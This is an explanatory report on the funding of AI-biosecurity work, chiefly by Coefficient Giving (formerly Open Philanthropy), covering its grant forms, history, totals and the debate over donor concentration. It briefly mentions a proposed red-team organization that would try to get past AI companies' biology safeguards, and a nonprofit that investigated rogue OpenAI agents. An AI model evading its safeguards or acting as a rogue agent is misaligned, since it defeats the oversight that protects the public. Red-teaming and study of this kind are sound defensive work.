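# Who funds AI-biosecurity work, and what depending on a few donors does to it

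## What AI-biosecurity work is and how donors pay for it

AI-biosecurity work covers how artificial intelligence changes the risk of a deliberate or accidental biological catastrophe, and how to defend against one. Nonprofits, universities, think tanks and AI companies do this work, and a few private donors pay for much of it. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

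### The risk and the work

One worry is that a chatbot could coach an untrained person through laboratory work that used to need a teacher. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The benefit looks smaller in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt a series of tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Among those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and AI companies have released much stronger models since.

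Trained scientists may gain more from AI models than novices do, because they can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), an overview for the training organization BlueDot Impact, cites tests in which models beat experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Those tests don't show that a model helps an expert make something new and dangerous. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for biosecurity projects that closed in May 2026, lists a test of this among the projects the donor might fund.

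Biological design tools learn from protein or DNA data instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to predict or design biological molecules. Of the best-performing tools, 23% have high misuse potential, and only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a digest of the scientific review of the same name. The skill needed to use these tools well has been a barrier, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may soon be able to run several of them in sequence across a whole workflow.

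It is uncertain how much all this adds to real-world danger, as the same international review acknowledges, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Making a weapon involves practical obstacles that no chatbot removes. Several AI companies nonetheless added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

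The field responds in several ways. Model evaluation means testing what an AI model can do, or will refuse to do, in biology. Some evaluations, including the trial by Hong and colleagues, measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without one. Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA for dangerous sequences, and checking the customers for dangerous intent. Pathogen detection increasingly relies on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Policy researchers draft rules and advise governments, and training programmes bring in people from other careers.

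Donors seldom budget for AI-biosecurity by itself. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund, for example, also pays for respirators, air disinfection and work on mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones). A total for "biosecurity grants" therefore overstates spending on AI-biosecurity, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

### How a catastrophic-risk donor chooses

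Most large donors give to causes they already care about. Effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010, asks them to compare causes explicitly and put money and careers where they do the most good. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Cari Tuna* traces her interest to a book whose message was "doing as much good as you can". Coefficient Giving funds plenty of work outside the movement's usual causes, but in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, posted on the same forum, it answered "Nope" when asked whether the new name changed its relationship with effective altruism.

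A catastrophic-risk donor applies the same comparison to rare global disasters. Announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) lists three criteria for choosing a cause: importance (how many individuals it affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little other philanthropy it attracts) and tractability (how much more progress money can buy). It uses lead poisoning as an example. About a million deaths a year are attributable to lead, philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, and blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30% after the country acted against lead in turmeric.

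The scheme is harder to apply to engineered pandemics, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of an event that has never happened. Coefficient Giving accepts that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less informative here. Its staff rely instead on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking proposals against one another, so decisions depend heavily on the judgment of a few people. The neglectedness test also produces some concentration of funding, because a donor that gives a lot to fields where others give little becomes their main funder.

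### Forms of payment, and what the payer controls

Whatever the form of funding, the donor decides whom to pay and whether to pay again. A recipient that will need a renewal has a reason to keep the donor happy, even when the grant has no conditions. The forms otherwise differ a good deal, and RAND, a large American policy research organization, has received several of them.

General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. The database Grantable lists $10.5 million in general support from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, to RAND in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense — General Support (2025)* (2026) records $4.6 million from Open Philanthropy to that commission in January 2025. After paying, the donor has no formal say over projects or findings, but it can still talk to the recipient. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re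 Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking is particularly proud of cases where staff encouraged grantees to come back with bigger plans.

A restricted grant pays for one named project or division. The donor chooses the question but should not influence the answer. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for Canary, a project to build better tests of AI systems, according to the copy of the grant page in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. Other donors also make restricted grants. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announces funding for a University of Virginia team to study how well AI models' benchmark scores track real laboratory ability.

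Some donors let an organization's chief executive decide how to spend a gift. Open Philanthropy recommended $14 million for RAND "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion", and Matheny put it towards biosecurity. The formal terms were about as unrestrictive as a donor can set, but the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme had recommended the gift, and Open Philanthropy filed it under biosecurity. It is unclear from the published description whether the two sides had an understanding beforehand. Gifts like this also shift power within the recipient organization towards whoever decides how to spend them.

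In regranting, a donor gives money to an intermediary, which chooses the final recipients. Coefficient Giving has financed regranting by Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that develops protective equipment and air disinfection. Because the donor chooses the intermediary, how much independence regranting adds depends on how far the two think alike, and in a small field they often know each other. Founders Pledge, an adviser that runs a pooled fund for catastrophic risks, recommended two biosecurity groups, SecureBio and IBBIS, alongside a research report. It discloses in *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* that the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme had reviewed the report. Christian Ruhl, who led Founders Pledge's work on catastrophic risks, now appears on the staff list in Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*.

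Anyone may apply to an open call for proposals, but the funder chooses the topics. In 2026 Coefficient Giving asked for projects in four areas: suppressing transmission, technical safeguards and governance, policy and advocacy, and building up the field. On AI and biology, it wanted evaluations credible enough to prompt action if a model triggers them, and safeguards that can detect or deter misuse. It told applicants it was much less likely to fund metagenomic detection, which was outside its core priorities. First applications were limited to 500 words, and staff could then help selected applicants refine or adjust their proposals. A call like this can influence people who never receive a grant, because they plan their work with its topics in mind.

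Third-party fellowships place people in offices that do not pay their salaries. The donor funds an intermediary, which selects and pays the fellow, and a government office or think tank supervises the daily work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in Washington, received $11.8 million in general support from Good Ventures in 2023, according to Grantable. The donor gives the fellow no instructions but does affect which kinds of expertise an understaffed office can get for free.

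AI companies pay evaluation fees when they hire an outside group to test a model, usually before release. As a customer, the company can set in the contract which version of the model the testers see, for how long, and what they may publish, which is more control than most grantmakers ask for. Industry can also fund research without buying a service. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker, were among the funders of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and each had one representative on its advisory board. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and worked without knowing who was in which group. These were strong safeguards against a funder bending the result, but the advisory board also authorized publication, so the funders had a say in the decision to release it.

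Equity investments buy a share of a for-profit company, which normally gives the investor a financial stake in the company's success and sometimes votes. That is awkward for a donor that also pays for advice on how to regulate AI. Coefficient Giving's standard practice is now to pass any equity from its AI and biosecurity investments straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither the grantmaker nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies, though they still choose which companies get capital.

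Help in kind includes free or cheap use of AI models, often as credits. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions discounts on its model Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions, and says the company runs them in-house because they have for-profit value as well as public benefit. Discounts and credits work only for the supplier's own product, and the supplier sets the terms of use. For a group whose job is to test that product, cheap access is a subsidy it could lose. Nonprofits can also attach conditions to help in kind. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing, and gives priority to projects willing to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

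### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Good Ventures holds the money and Coefficient Giving advises on where to give it. Good Ventures' *Governance* describes a private foundation with a board of three: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz, and Divesh Makan of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. The foundation has no staff of its own, and Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes its service as "outsourced foundation staff." The arrangement grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Coefficient Giving has been independent of GiveWell since 2017.

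A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving generally investigates a proposal first, and typically now needs active sign-off from only one other person. The organization then recommends the grant, and one of several legal entities pays it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* names the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity and a social welfare organization (an American legal form that allows more lobbying).

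The adviser and the donor are legally separate but closely linked. Coefficient Giving describes two boards, one for the company that employs the grantmakers and one for the research nonprofit. Tuna chairs both, and Moskovitz is a member of both. Before the name change, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* stated that the couple funded most of its grantmaking and also covered its operating costs, so they paid for the advice as well as the grants.

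The couple seem to defer to Open Philanthropy's staff day to day. In 2023 Good Ventures paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations and about $4 million on grants in other areas that interested the foundation. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna stressed the value of letting the people with the deepest understanding set direction, even towards work that felt less intuitive to her. But the donors still have the final say. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced changes in what it would fund, and Open Philanthropy's chief executive relayed them to the effective altruism community (Berger 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*).

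Other donors have joined since. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the grantmaker directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures therefore provided roughly four-fifths of the total across all causes, though the split for biosecurity alone could be quite different.

### Concentration, and the dispute about it

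Funder concentration is the degree to which income comes from few sources. One simple measure is the largest-funder share, the share of an organization's or field's income that comes from its biggest funder. Another is the effective number of funders, which weights donors by how much they give, so a group with one huge donor and nine tiny ones scores close to one. An organization and its field can differ on both measures. Regranting makes both harder to interpret, because three intermediaries may be passing on one donor's money.

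Grantmakers know that dependence on a few donors is a problem. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's own operations at 20% of its operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017). In biosecurity, the field depends on Coefficient Giving more than the donor depends on the field. Coefficient Giving reports biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, a steep rise for a small field. These grants are a modest part of the donor's budget, so it could change its mind about biosecurity without much disruption to itself. With Good Ventures, it has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's global health recommendations for 2026 through 2028, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026).

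People disagree about whether relying on a few donors sustains the field or gives those donors too much control over it. Defenders say these donors built a field nobody else would pay for. Companies earn little by preventing a pandemic, and governments have spent billions on health security without focusing on the worst cases. A former senior American policymaker told Founders Pledge that "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded." Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments must justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders, while philanthropy faces fewer such constraints and can back ideas too early or too unusual for either.

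Critics object to that same freedom because no voter or shareholder can overrule the few donors who have it. They argue that if one grantmaker's staff choose the topics, the organizations and many of the people, the field will adopt that grantmaker's view of the danger, and researchers who depend on its money will be slow to contradict it or the companies it is close to. They also worry about where future funding will come from. Stan (2026) observed in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a nonprofit which investigated rogue OpenAI agents runs on a Coefficient Giving grant, and that the next wave of such funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies.

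## How Open Philanthropy became the field's main donor

Open Philanthropy chose to work on biosecurity before it employed any specialists in the field. In 2014, when it was a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, its staff were comparing global catastrophic risks, meaning events bad enough to change humanity's long-term course. It has since changed its mind more than once about which biological dangers matter most, and its spending on biosecurity stayed fairly modest until 2025.

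### Choosing the cause, 2014 to 2016

In June 2014, Berger wrote in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that biosecurity would be his first choice of cause if he had to choose that day. He ranked most natural risks low. NASA had already tracked more than 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption. Climate change and nuclear security seemed more serious, but other philanthropists were already giving hundreds of millions of dollars a year to climate change and tens of millions to nuclear security.

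Biosecurity covered a credible present danger, pandemic flu, and a more speculative one from new biotechnology. The American government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. Among American foundations, Berger knew of only one active donor, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which gave fairly little, and one former donor, the Sloan Foundation. He saw an opening because a little private money might influence a lot of public money. He was less confident that a donor could measure its results, and he still considered what to fund an open question.

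By early 2015 Open Philanthropy had made biosecurity its top priority among these risks, partly because the field was large and complicated enough to need a full-time specialist. Far fewer people worked on geoengineering or AI risk. Elon Musk had also just committed $10 million to AI safety research, which made it hard to tell what gaps would remain there. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa might have drawn other donors into biosecurity, but the staff thought those donors were unlikely to take most of the good opportunities.

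Open Philanthropy's job advertisement for the specialist, *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, mentioned a starting budget of $10 million to $15 million a year. The role covered both natural and man-made outbreaks, and possible projects ranged from vaccines and disease surveillance to policy on dual-use research, which is legitimate science that someone could also use to cause harm.

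The first grant, in 2015, was $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a bipartisan group of former officials that later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The panel needed about $570,000. By February 2015 it had raised about $125,000, all from the biodefence industry, and uncertainty about money had delayed one of its meetings. Open Philanthropy published a long explanation of the grant that included its doubts. It expected the panel to think more about American defence than about the world as a whole, and to worry more than Open Philanthropy did about agents like anthrax that don't spread from person to person. It made the grant anyway, partly so that its staff, who did not feel able to rank biosecurity policies themselves, could learn from watching a group of experts try to do so.

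### The first large grants

Jaime Yassif became the programme's specialist. According to her biography in U.S. Congress' *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), she recommended and managed about $40 million in grants, "which rebuilt the field". Witnesses or their employers usually supply such biographies, so that judgement is probably not independent. Still, $40 million could plausibly be credited with rebuilding the field, even though the government was spending billions on it.

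The largest early grant was $16 million over three years, from 2017, to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Open Philanthropy considered it the leading American think tank on biosecurity, but thought that reliance on government grants and contracts had limited its independence. The grant would raise the centre's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million and supply roughly two-thirds of the new total. This made the centre less dependent on the government but very dependent on Open Philanthropy, though Open Philanthropy let it choose most of its own projects. The centre would spend about a third of its money and staff time on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy cared more about these risks than the centre did, and planned to work with the centre's staff on which projects to put first. A renewal of $19.5 million followed in 2019, according to Good Ventures' *CHS — Biosecurity,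 Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)*.

By February 2017, Moskovitz and Tuna had "emerged as top new funders" in biosecurity, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People*. But Open Philanthropy was far from being the main donor to pandemic preparedness as a whole. The founders of CEPI, an international coalition that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases, had just raised around $490 million. Open Philanthropy had a strong position in independent policy research, which had little other private money, and was about to have a stronger one in an even smaller area.

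### Narrowing to the worst cases

At an effective altruism conference, Zabel (2017) said that Open Philanthropy was concentrating on global catastrophic biological risks. She meant events that would kill or severely harm a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 flu, perhaps causing hundreds of millions or billions of deaths. Ebola and Zika, though terrible for their victims, did not qualify.

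Zabel's colleagues' best guess was that deliberate attacks posed the highest risk of derailing civilization, laboratory accidents a medium risk, and natural outbreaks a low one. Three years earlier, Berger had called natural pandemics the greatest current threat. The two views are compatible, because Berger was describing present dangers and Zabel was asking what could derail civilization, but they point to different grants. Zabel argued that no natural disease had come close to ending civilization in the recent past, and she knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen wiping out a mammal species. She acknowledged that global travel might make the past a poor guide, and that deliberate attacks had little precedent either. The case for putting attacks first therefore depended on what gene editing and cheap DNA synthesis might make possible, and she expected many people to disagree with it.

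Most of the field worked on smaller events. Zabel said that until recently it had been almost taboo to discuss anything that would kill more than a million people. She partly blamed scarce funding, which pushed researchers towards common, small outbreaks where their work would look relevant. A new donor interested in much larger events could presumably shift research towards those. In November 2017 the programme paid $65,308 for a study of whether disease could threaten humanity's existence, according to Open Philanthropy's *David Manheim — Research on Existential Risk from Infectious Disease*.

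Zabel (2018) reports in *Open Philanthropy Project Update on Biosecurity* that many people submitted articles when the Johns Hopkins centre devoted a special issue of its journal to catastrophic biological risks. Others feared that speculative dangers would divert effort from people who were already suffering, which she thought was a reasonable worry. Her team had also begun paying for graduate study and internships for people who shared its concern with the worst cases, and had accepted six. She worried that applicants might take the money as a strong endorsement of career paths that Open Philanthropy did not yet understand well.

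Yassif then left for a grantee, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which announced her arrival together with a new grant from Open Philanthropy. Andrew Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy's programme in 2019 and now runs it. He had spent five years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extreme risks, and had been through the Johns Hopkins centre's programme for emerging leaders, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. The 2019 grant to the centre helped pay for that leadership programme. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they leave few experienced people unconnected to the donor.

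### COVID-19

The pandemic seems to have changed the programme less than one might expect. Coefficient Giving wrote on its old fund page that COVID-19 had "strengthened our resolve" to stop anything worse, but its main biosecurity grants of 2020 went largely to organizations it already supported, such as NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed the pandemic response separately. That response included money for Stanford University to test an antiviral drug. The science budget paid for some of the research, including $1.3 million for a study of infection rates in the San Francisco Bay Area (Longterm Wiki, *UC Berkeley — Research on Rapid COVID-19 Serology Testing*). The plan for 2021 kept the same causes and the same overall target of more than $200 million, and did not single out biosecurity for expansion.

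This restraint makes sense because Coefficient Giving focuses mainly on events worse than COVID-19, which it describes as "far from a worst-case scenario". It therefore had less reason to reorganize around the pandemic.

Governments did not take over the work either. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a Founders Pledge guide for donors, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny, who had led technology policy at the White House, said policymakers had "pandemic fatigue", and the director of the Johns Hopkins centre said much the same. Both ran organizations that received Open Philanthropy money, so they had an interest in continued donations, but they also knew Washington well. The FTX Future Fund, a new donor with similar priorities, appeared in 2022 and collapsed within the year.

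### The turn to AI

Open Philanthropy ran AI and biosecurity as separate programmes, and the AI programme paid for some of the work where they meet. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reports that its technical safety team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of AI agents, and that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of them to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. A $37,000 study of how groups of experts perform on a virology test also came under the AI programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

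The biosecurity programme's own grants looked more traditional. One page of Open Philanthropy's database, covering roughly 2023 to 2025, lists 24 biosecurity grants, none with AI in its title. The drug companies Exscientia and Eradivir received $3.3 million between them for work on antiviral drugs. SecureBio received $3.4 million for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which searches for new pathogens by metagenomic sequencing. The University of Pretoria received about $755,000 to study far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. The titles probably understate the AI work, because a group such as SecureBio could also spend general support on it.

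In March 2025 Emily Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy's president, took charge of AI grantmaking as well as biosecurity. Berger noted that month that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently said their models were approaching the point where they could help design biological weapons. A hiring notice later that year, *Open Philanthropy's Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, listed the intersection of AI and catastrophic biological risk among the team's interests. It said AI risks might be larger overall but called the strategy against biological risks "much clearer".

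Snyder-Beattie published that strategy in October 2025 as the first post on the team's new blog, which Klemin (2025) announced in *Open Philanthropy Update*. In *The Four Pillars* he argued that listing dangerous pathogens and preparing a drug or vaccine for each would fail against a determined attacker, who could make one that was not on the list. But every pathogen has to enter a body to do harm, and one that causes a catastrophe also has to spread. Defences built on those facts should work even against a germ nobody has foreseen.

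His first pillar is protective equipment, above all the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask. A typical one costs less than $50, keeps for more than ten years in storage and filters out 99% of incoming particles. If it filters exhaled air equally well and everyone wears one, exposure falls by a factor of 100 when the air is breathed out and another 100 when it is breathed in, or 10,000 altogether. The second, "biohardening", is making buildings safe with filters, disinfectant vapours or ultraviolet light. The third is detecting any pathogen early, whether known or unknown, and the fourth is developing medical countermeasures quickly once scientists have identified the threat.

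Snyder-Beattie thought that the first three pillars might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Half of that would buy 30 million respirators for essential workers in the United States. He estimated that work on improvised biohardening would cost perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year, and detection under about $100 million a year. The plan depends on frightened people wearing their masks properly and having somewhere clean to eat and sleep. He was less confident that it would protect people working outdoors against mirror bacteria, which might persist in soil and dust. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that Open Philanthropy also funds, reported in its introduction to an interview with him that his team thinks the plan could reduce the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe by at least half. That estimate would be very hard to test.

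AI is a small part of this plan. It may make an attack more likely, but a respirator works the same way whether or not AI helped design the virus.

### What the 2026 call asked for

AI became much more prominent six months later, when the team opened its call for proposals. The team wanted to "spend more and spend faster" and expected to direct more than $100 million that year (cwbakerlee, 2026, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*).

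The change is clearest in the category of technical safeguards and governance. In 2017 Zabel named states, small groups and individuals as possible attackers. Coefficient Giving now also wanted to keep AI agents from acquiring biological weapons. One project suggested in the call was an organization that would regularly try to get past AI companies' safeguards, as a well-resourced group might. Another would measure how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are catching up on skills relevant to bioweapons. A third would find out whether particular biological datasets are a real bottleneck for dangerous AI models. Coefficient Giving also proposed using AI to find and fix weaknesses in synthesis screening, an older concern.

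The work on transmission suppression was based more on the pillars than on AI. Examples included air filters made from household textiles and a cheap device for counting particles inside a respirator. In policy, the early grants had mostly paid established groups to work out what the government should do. The 2026 call had specific aims, such as enforceable laws on gene synthesis screening in the United States and the European Union, and government stockpiles of respirators. Field-building, which had started with six students, now included proposals for an incubator that matches co-founders, a university fellowship for computational biologists and a series of investigative articles at a news outlet. Coefficient Giving especially encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by a concrete real-world result.

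The call placed germicidal ultraviolet light, broad medical countermeasures and detection by sequencing outside its core priorities, so projects like those in Pretoria and at the Nucleic Acid Observatory would have to meet a higher standard for funding. Detection and medical countermeasures are two of Snyder-Beattie's four pillars, and the call did not explain why they had become lower priorities. It suggested lobbying for sustained government funding of detection, which may mean that Coefficient Giving would like governments to pay for it. Threats to agriculture were also outside the core, and the reason is easier to find. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a sequel to *The Four Pillars*, attributed more than 95% of the risk to attacks on people and less than 5% to attacks on farming.

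The shift toward AI explains only part of the difference between the early grants and the 2026 call. It brought new projects and made the work feel more urgent. The emphasis on masks and clean air came from the earlier decision to plan for the worst cases and from more recent alarm over mirror bacteria.

### Larger grants, made faster

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving published yearly totals for biosecurity and for its larger portfolio of AI safety, security and field-building:

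| Year | Biosecurity | AI safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | more than $150 million so far | on track for over $1 billion |

In 2024 Open Philanthropy's biosecurity spending was still only two or three times what the job advertisement had proposed about a decade earlier. It then grew fivefold in less than two years. AI spending roughly doubled in 2025, so biosecurity spending remained a little under a fifth of AI spending.

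The head of grantmaking for both areas gave two main reasons for the hurry. One was that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, might arrive within a few years. She had shortened her forecast because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of the technology. The other was a possible wave of new philanthropy. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so funding them now should leave them better able to use new money later. Berger had also predicted, in March 2026, that the AI boom would produce a surge of new giving. One possible source is the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI.

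Coefficient Giving also sped up its grantmaking by shortening investigations, cutting steps that caused delay and requiring fewer people to approve a typical grant. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2015, a $300,000 grant came with a published essay on its rationale, its risks and the questions to ask afterwards. The new approach suits a donor that believes time is short, but it gives colleagues and outsiders less chance to catch mistakes.

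Staff now also try to create organizations they think should exist. Through a new scheme, Project Tailwind, they are looking for founders in AI safety. The most striking examples of speed and size also come from AI safety, so it is harder to tell how much biosecurity grantmaking has changed. In his March letter, Berger acknowledged a danger in this more active role and warned against believing that a funder has all the answers and can fit grantees into its plan "almost like subcontractors".

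### Why the published totals don't match

In June 2026, the biosecurity fund's page listed "140+" grants and "$260+ million". The dollar figure is hard to reconcile with the yearly totals, which add up to more than $245 million for 2024 to September 2026 alone. That would leave about $15 million for the previous nine years, but in that period Yassif alone recommended about $40 million in grants, and the 2019 Johns Hopkins renewal added another $19.5 million.

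Part of the gap may be timing, since the September total could include large grants from the summer. According to Berger's 2025 review, the grants database also generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy advised other donors to give, which was about 15% of what it raised or directed across all causes in 2024. The fund's page probably relies on the database, so it would omit that money too. Some grants also appear late because of a backlog, and a few never appear, for reasons that include safety, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*. Secrecy makes more sense in biosecurity than in most fields, because describing a project can itself point to a weakness. These explanations are plausible, but the amounts involved aren't given, so the yearly totals are the better guide to recent spending and the fund's page is best read as a minimum.

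### Smaller donors with a similar outlook

Several smaller donors and advisers, including Founders Pledge and Sentinel Bio, also prioritize catastrophic risks. Effective Giving and Longview Philanthropy advise wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Published figures for what each spends on biosecurity are scarce, so Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding is difficult to calculate.

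The funders' sources of money overlap less than their sources of advice. The two outside reviewers of Founders Pledge's guide, Snyder-Beattie and Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving, were both grantmakers who already shared its concern with extreme risks. Tallinn's fortune gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund income that does not depend on Moskovitz and Tuna, but the fund draws on many of the same ideas about extreme risk.

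Open Philanthropy also began advising other donors. By early 2025 it had given dozens of them recommendations for grants worth tens of millions of dollars, across nearly all its causes. Berger presented this as a way to give grantees a more diverse set of donors. It does protect grantees if one donor runs out of money or loses interest, but much less if Coefficient Giving's staff decide that a project is no longer worth funding.

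## Which organizations receive the money and how concentrated it is

Open Philanthropy lists 24 biosecurity grants from mid-2023 to early 2025, worth $32.1 million in total. About half of the money, $16.4 million, went to think tanks and other policy groups that advise governments. Nonprofits that develop technology received $9.4 million, companies $3.3 million and universities $2.7 million. The rest paid for things like a networking event and conference fellowships.

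Four organizations together received 76% of the total: SecureBio, the Council on Strategic Risks (an American security policy institute), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

The list is incomplete, though. The 2024 grants on it total about $18 million, while Coefficient Giving has since put that year's biosecurity spending at $30 million. The list also omits the biosecurity gift to RAND, which stood at $14 million in May 2024. Including it would raise the policy groups' share to about two-thirds.

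The published amounts below for the main recipients span a longer period and include grants from the AI programme. All are minimums, and several cover work that has little to do with biology.

| Recipient | Published total | Period | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | $56 million | 2023–2025 | $14 million filed under biosecurity |
| Georgetown's CSET | $55 million | 2019 | Founding grant only |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $35.6 million | 2017–2024 | Almost all from two grants |
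| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | $14.4 million | 2015–2025 | Excludes a 2018 grant |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $12.4 million | 2020–2024 | Six grants |
| Horizon Institute | $11.9 million | 2022–2023 | Covers several technologies |
| SecureBio | $9.4 million | 2022–2025 | Biosecurity programme only |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $5.1 million | 2024 | General support |
| Early-career individuals | $3.3 million | from 2021 | Three rounds of funding |
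| Blueprint Biosecurity | $0.95 million | 2023–2024 | Excludes money for regranting |
| Brown University's Pandemic Center | $0.45 million | 2025 | One grant |
| MIT Media Lab | $0.26 million | 2025 | One research group |

Few of the published amounts are from 2026, although Coefficient Giving spent more on biosecurity in the first part of that year than in 2024 and 2025 combined. In *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups report their own news, Coefficient Giving named several new grantees but gave no amounts. The grantees included Pivotal Research, for a biodefence fellowship, and ProEquip, which works on stockpiling protective equipment.

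### Think tanks and commissions

RAND received at least eight gifts between April 2023 and September 2025, and Open Philanthropy filed seven of them under AI. The earliest was $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. In October 2023, RAND received a further gift of $10.5 million. Its president, Jason Matheny, used this for the same programme and fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

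Later gifts were mostly smaller. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* each record $2.5 million. Open Philanthropy lists another $5 million for 2024 and also gave $6 million that Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The $10 million for Canary, the project on testing AI systems, dates from September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

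It is hard to tell how much of this AI money paid for work on biology. A research fund for "emerging technology" could easily pay for a study of engineered viruses, while a centre for China studies probably would not. RAND's income for AI-biosecurity is therefore more than the one gift filed under biosecurity but less, probably much less, than the total of all eight gifts.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy's founding grant in 2019 was $55 million over five years, almost as much as all eight RAND gifts combined. CSET has published on biotechnology, but most of its work concerns AI, computer chips and competition with China.

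The smaller policy groups are easier to classify. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to the Council on Strategic Risks, all for biosecurity or the prevention of biological weapons. The first was $410,000 in March 2020, and a single grant of $6.5 million in November 2024 accounts for more than half of the total. Four of the six pay at least partly for fellowships, so some of this think tank funding also pays for training.

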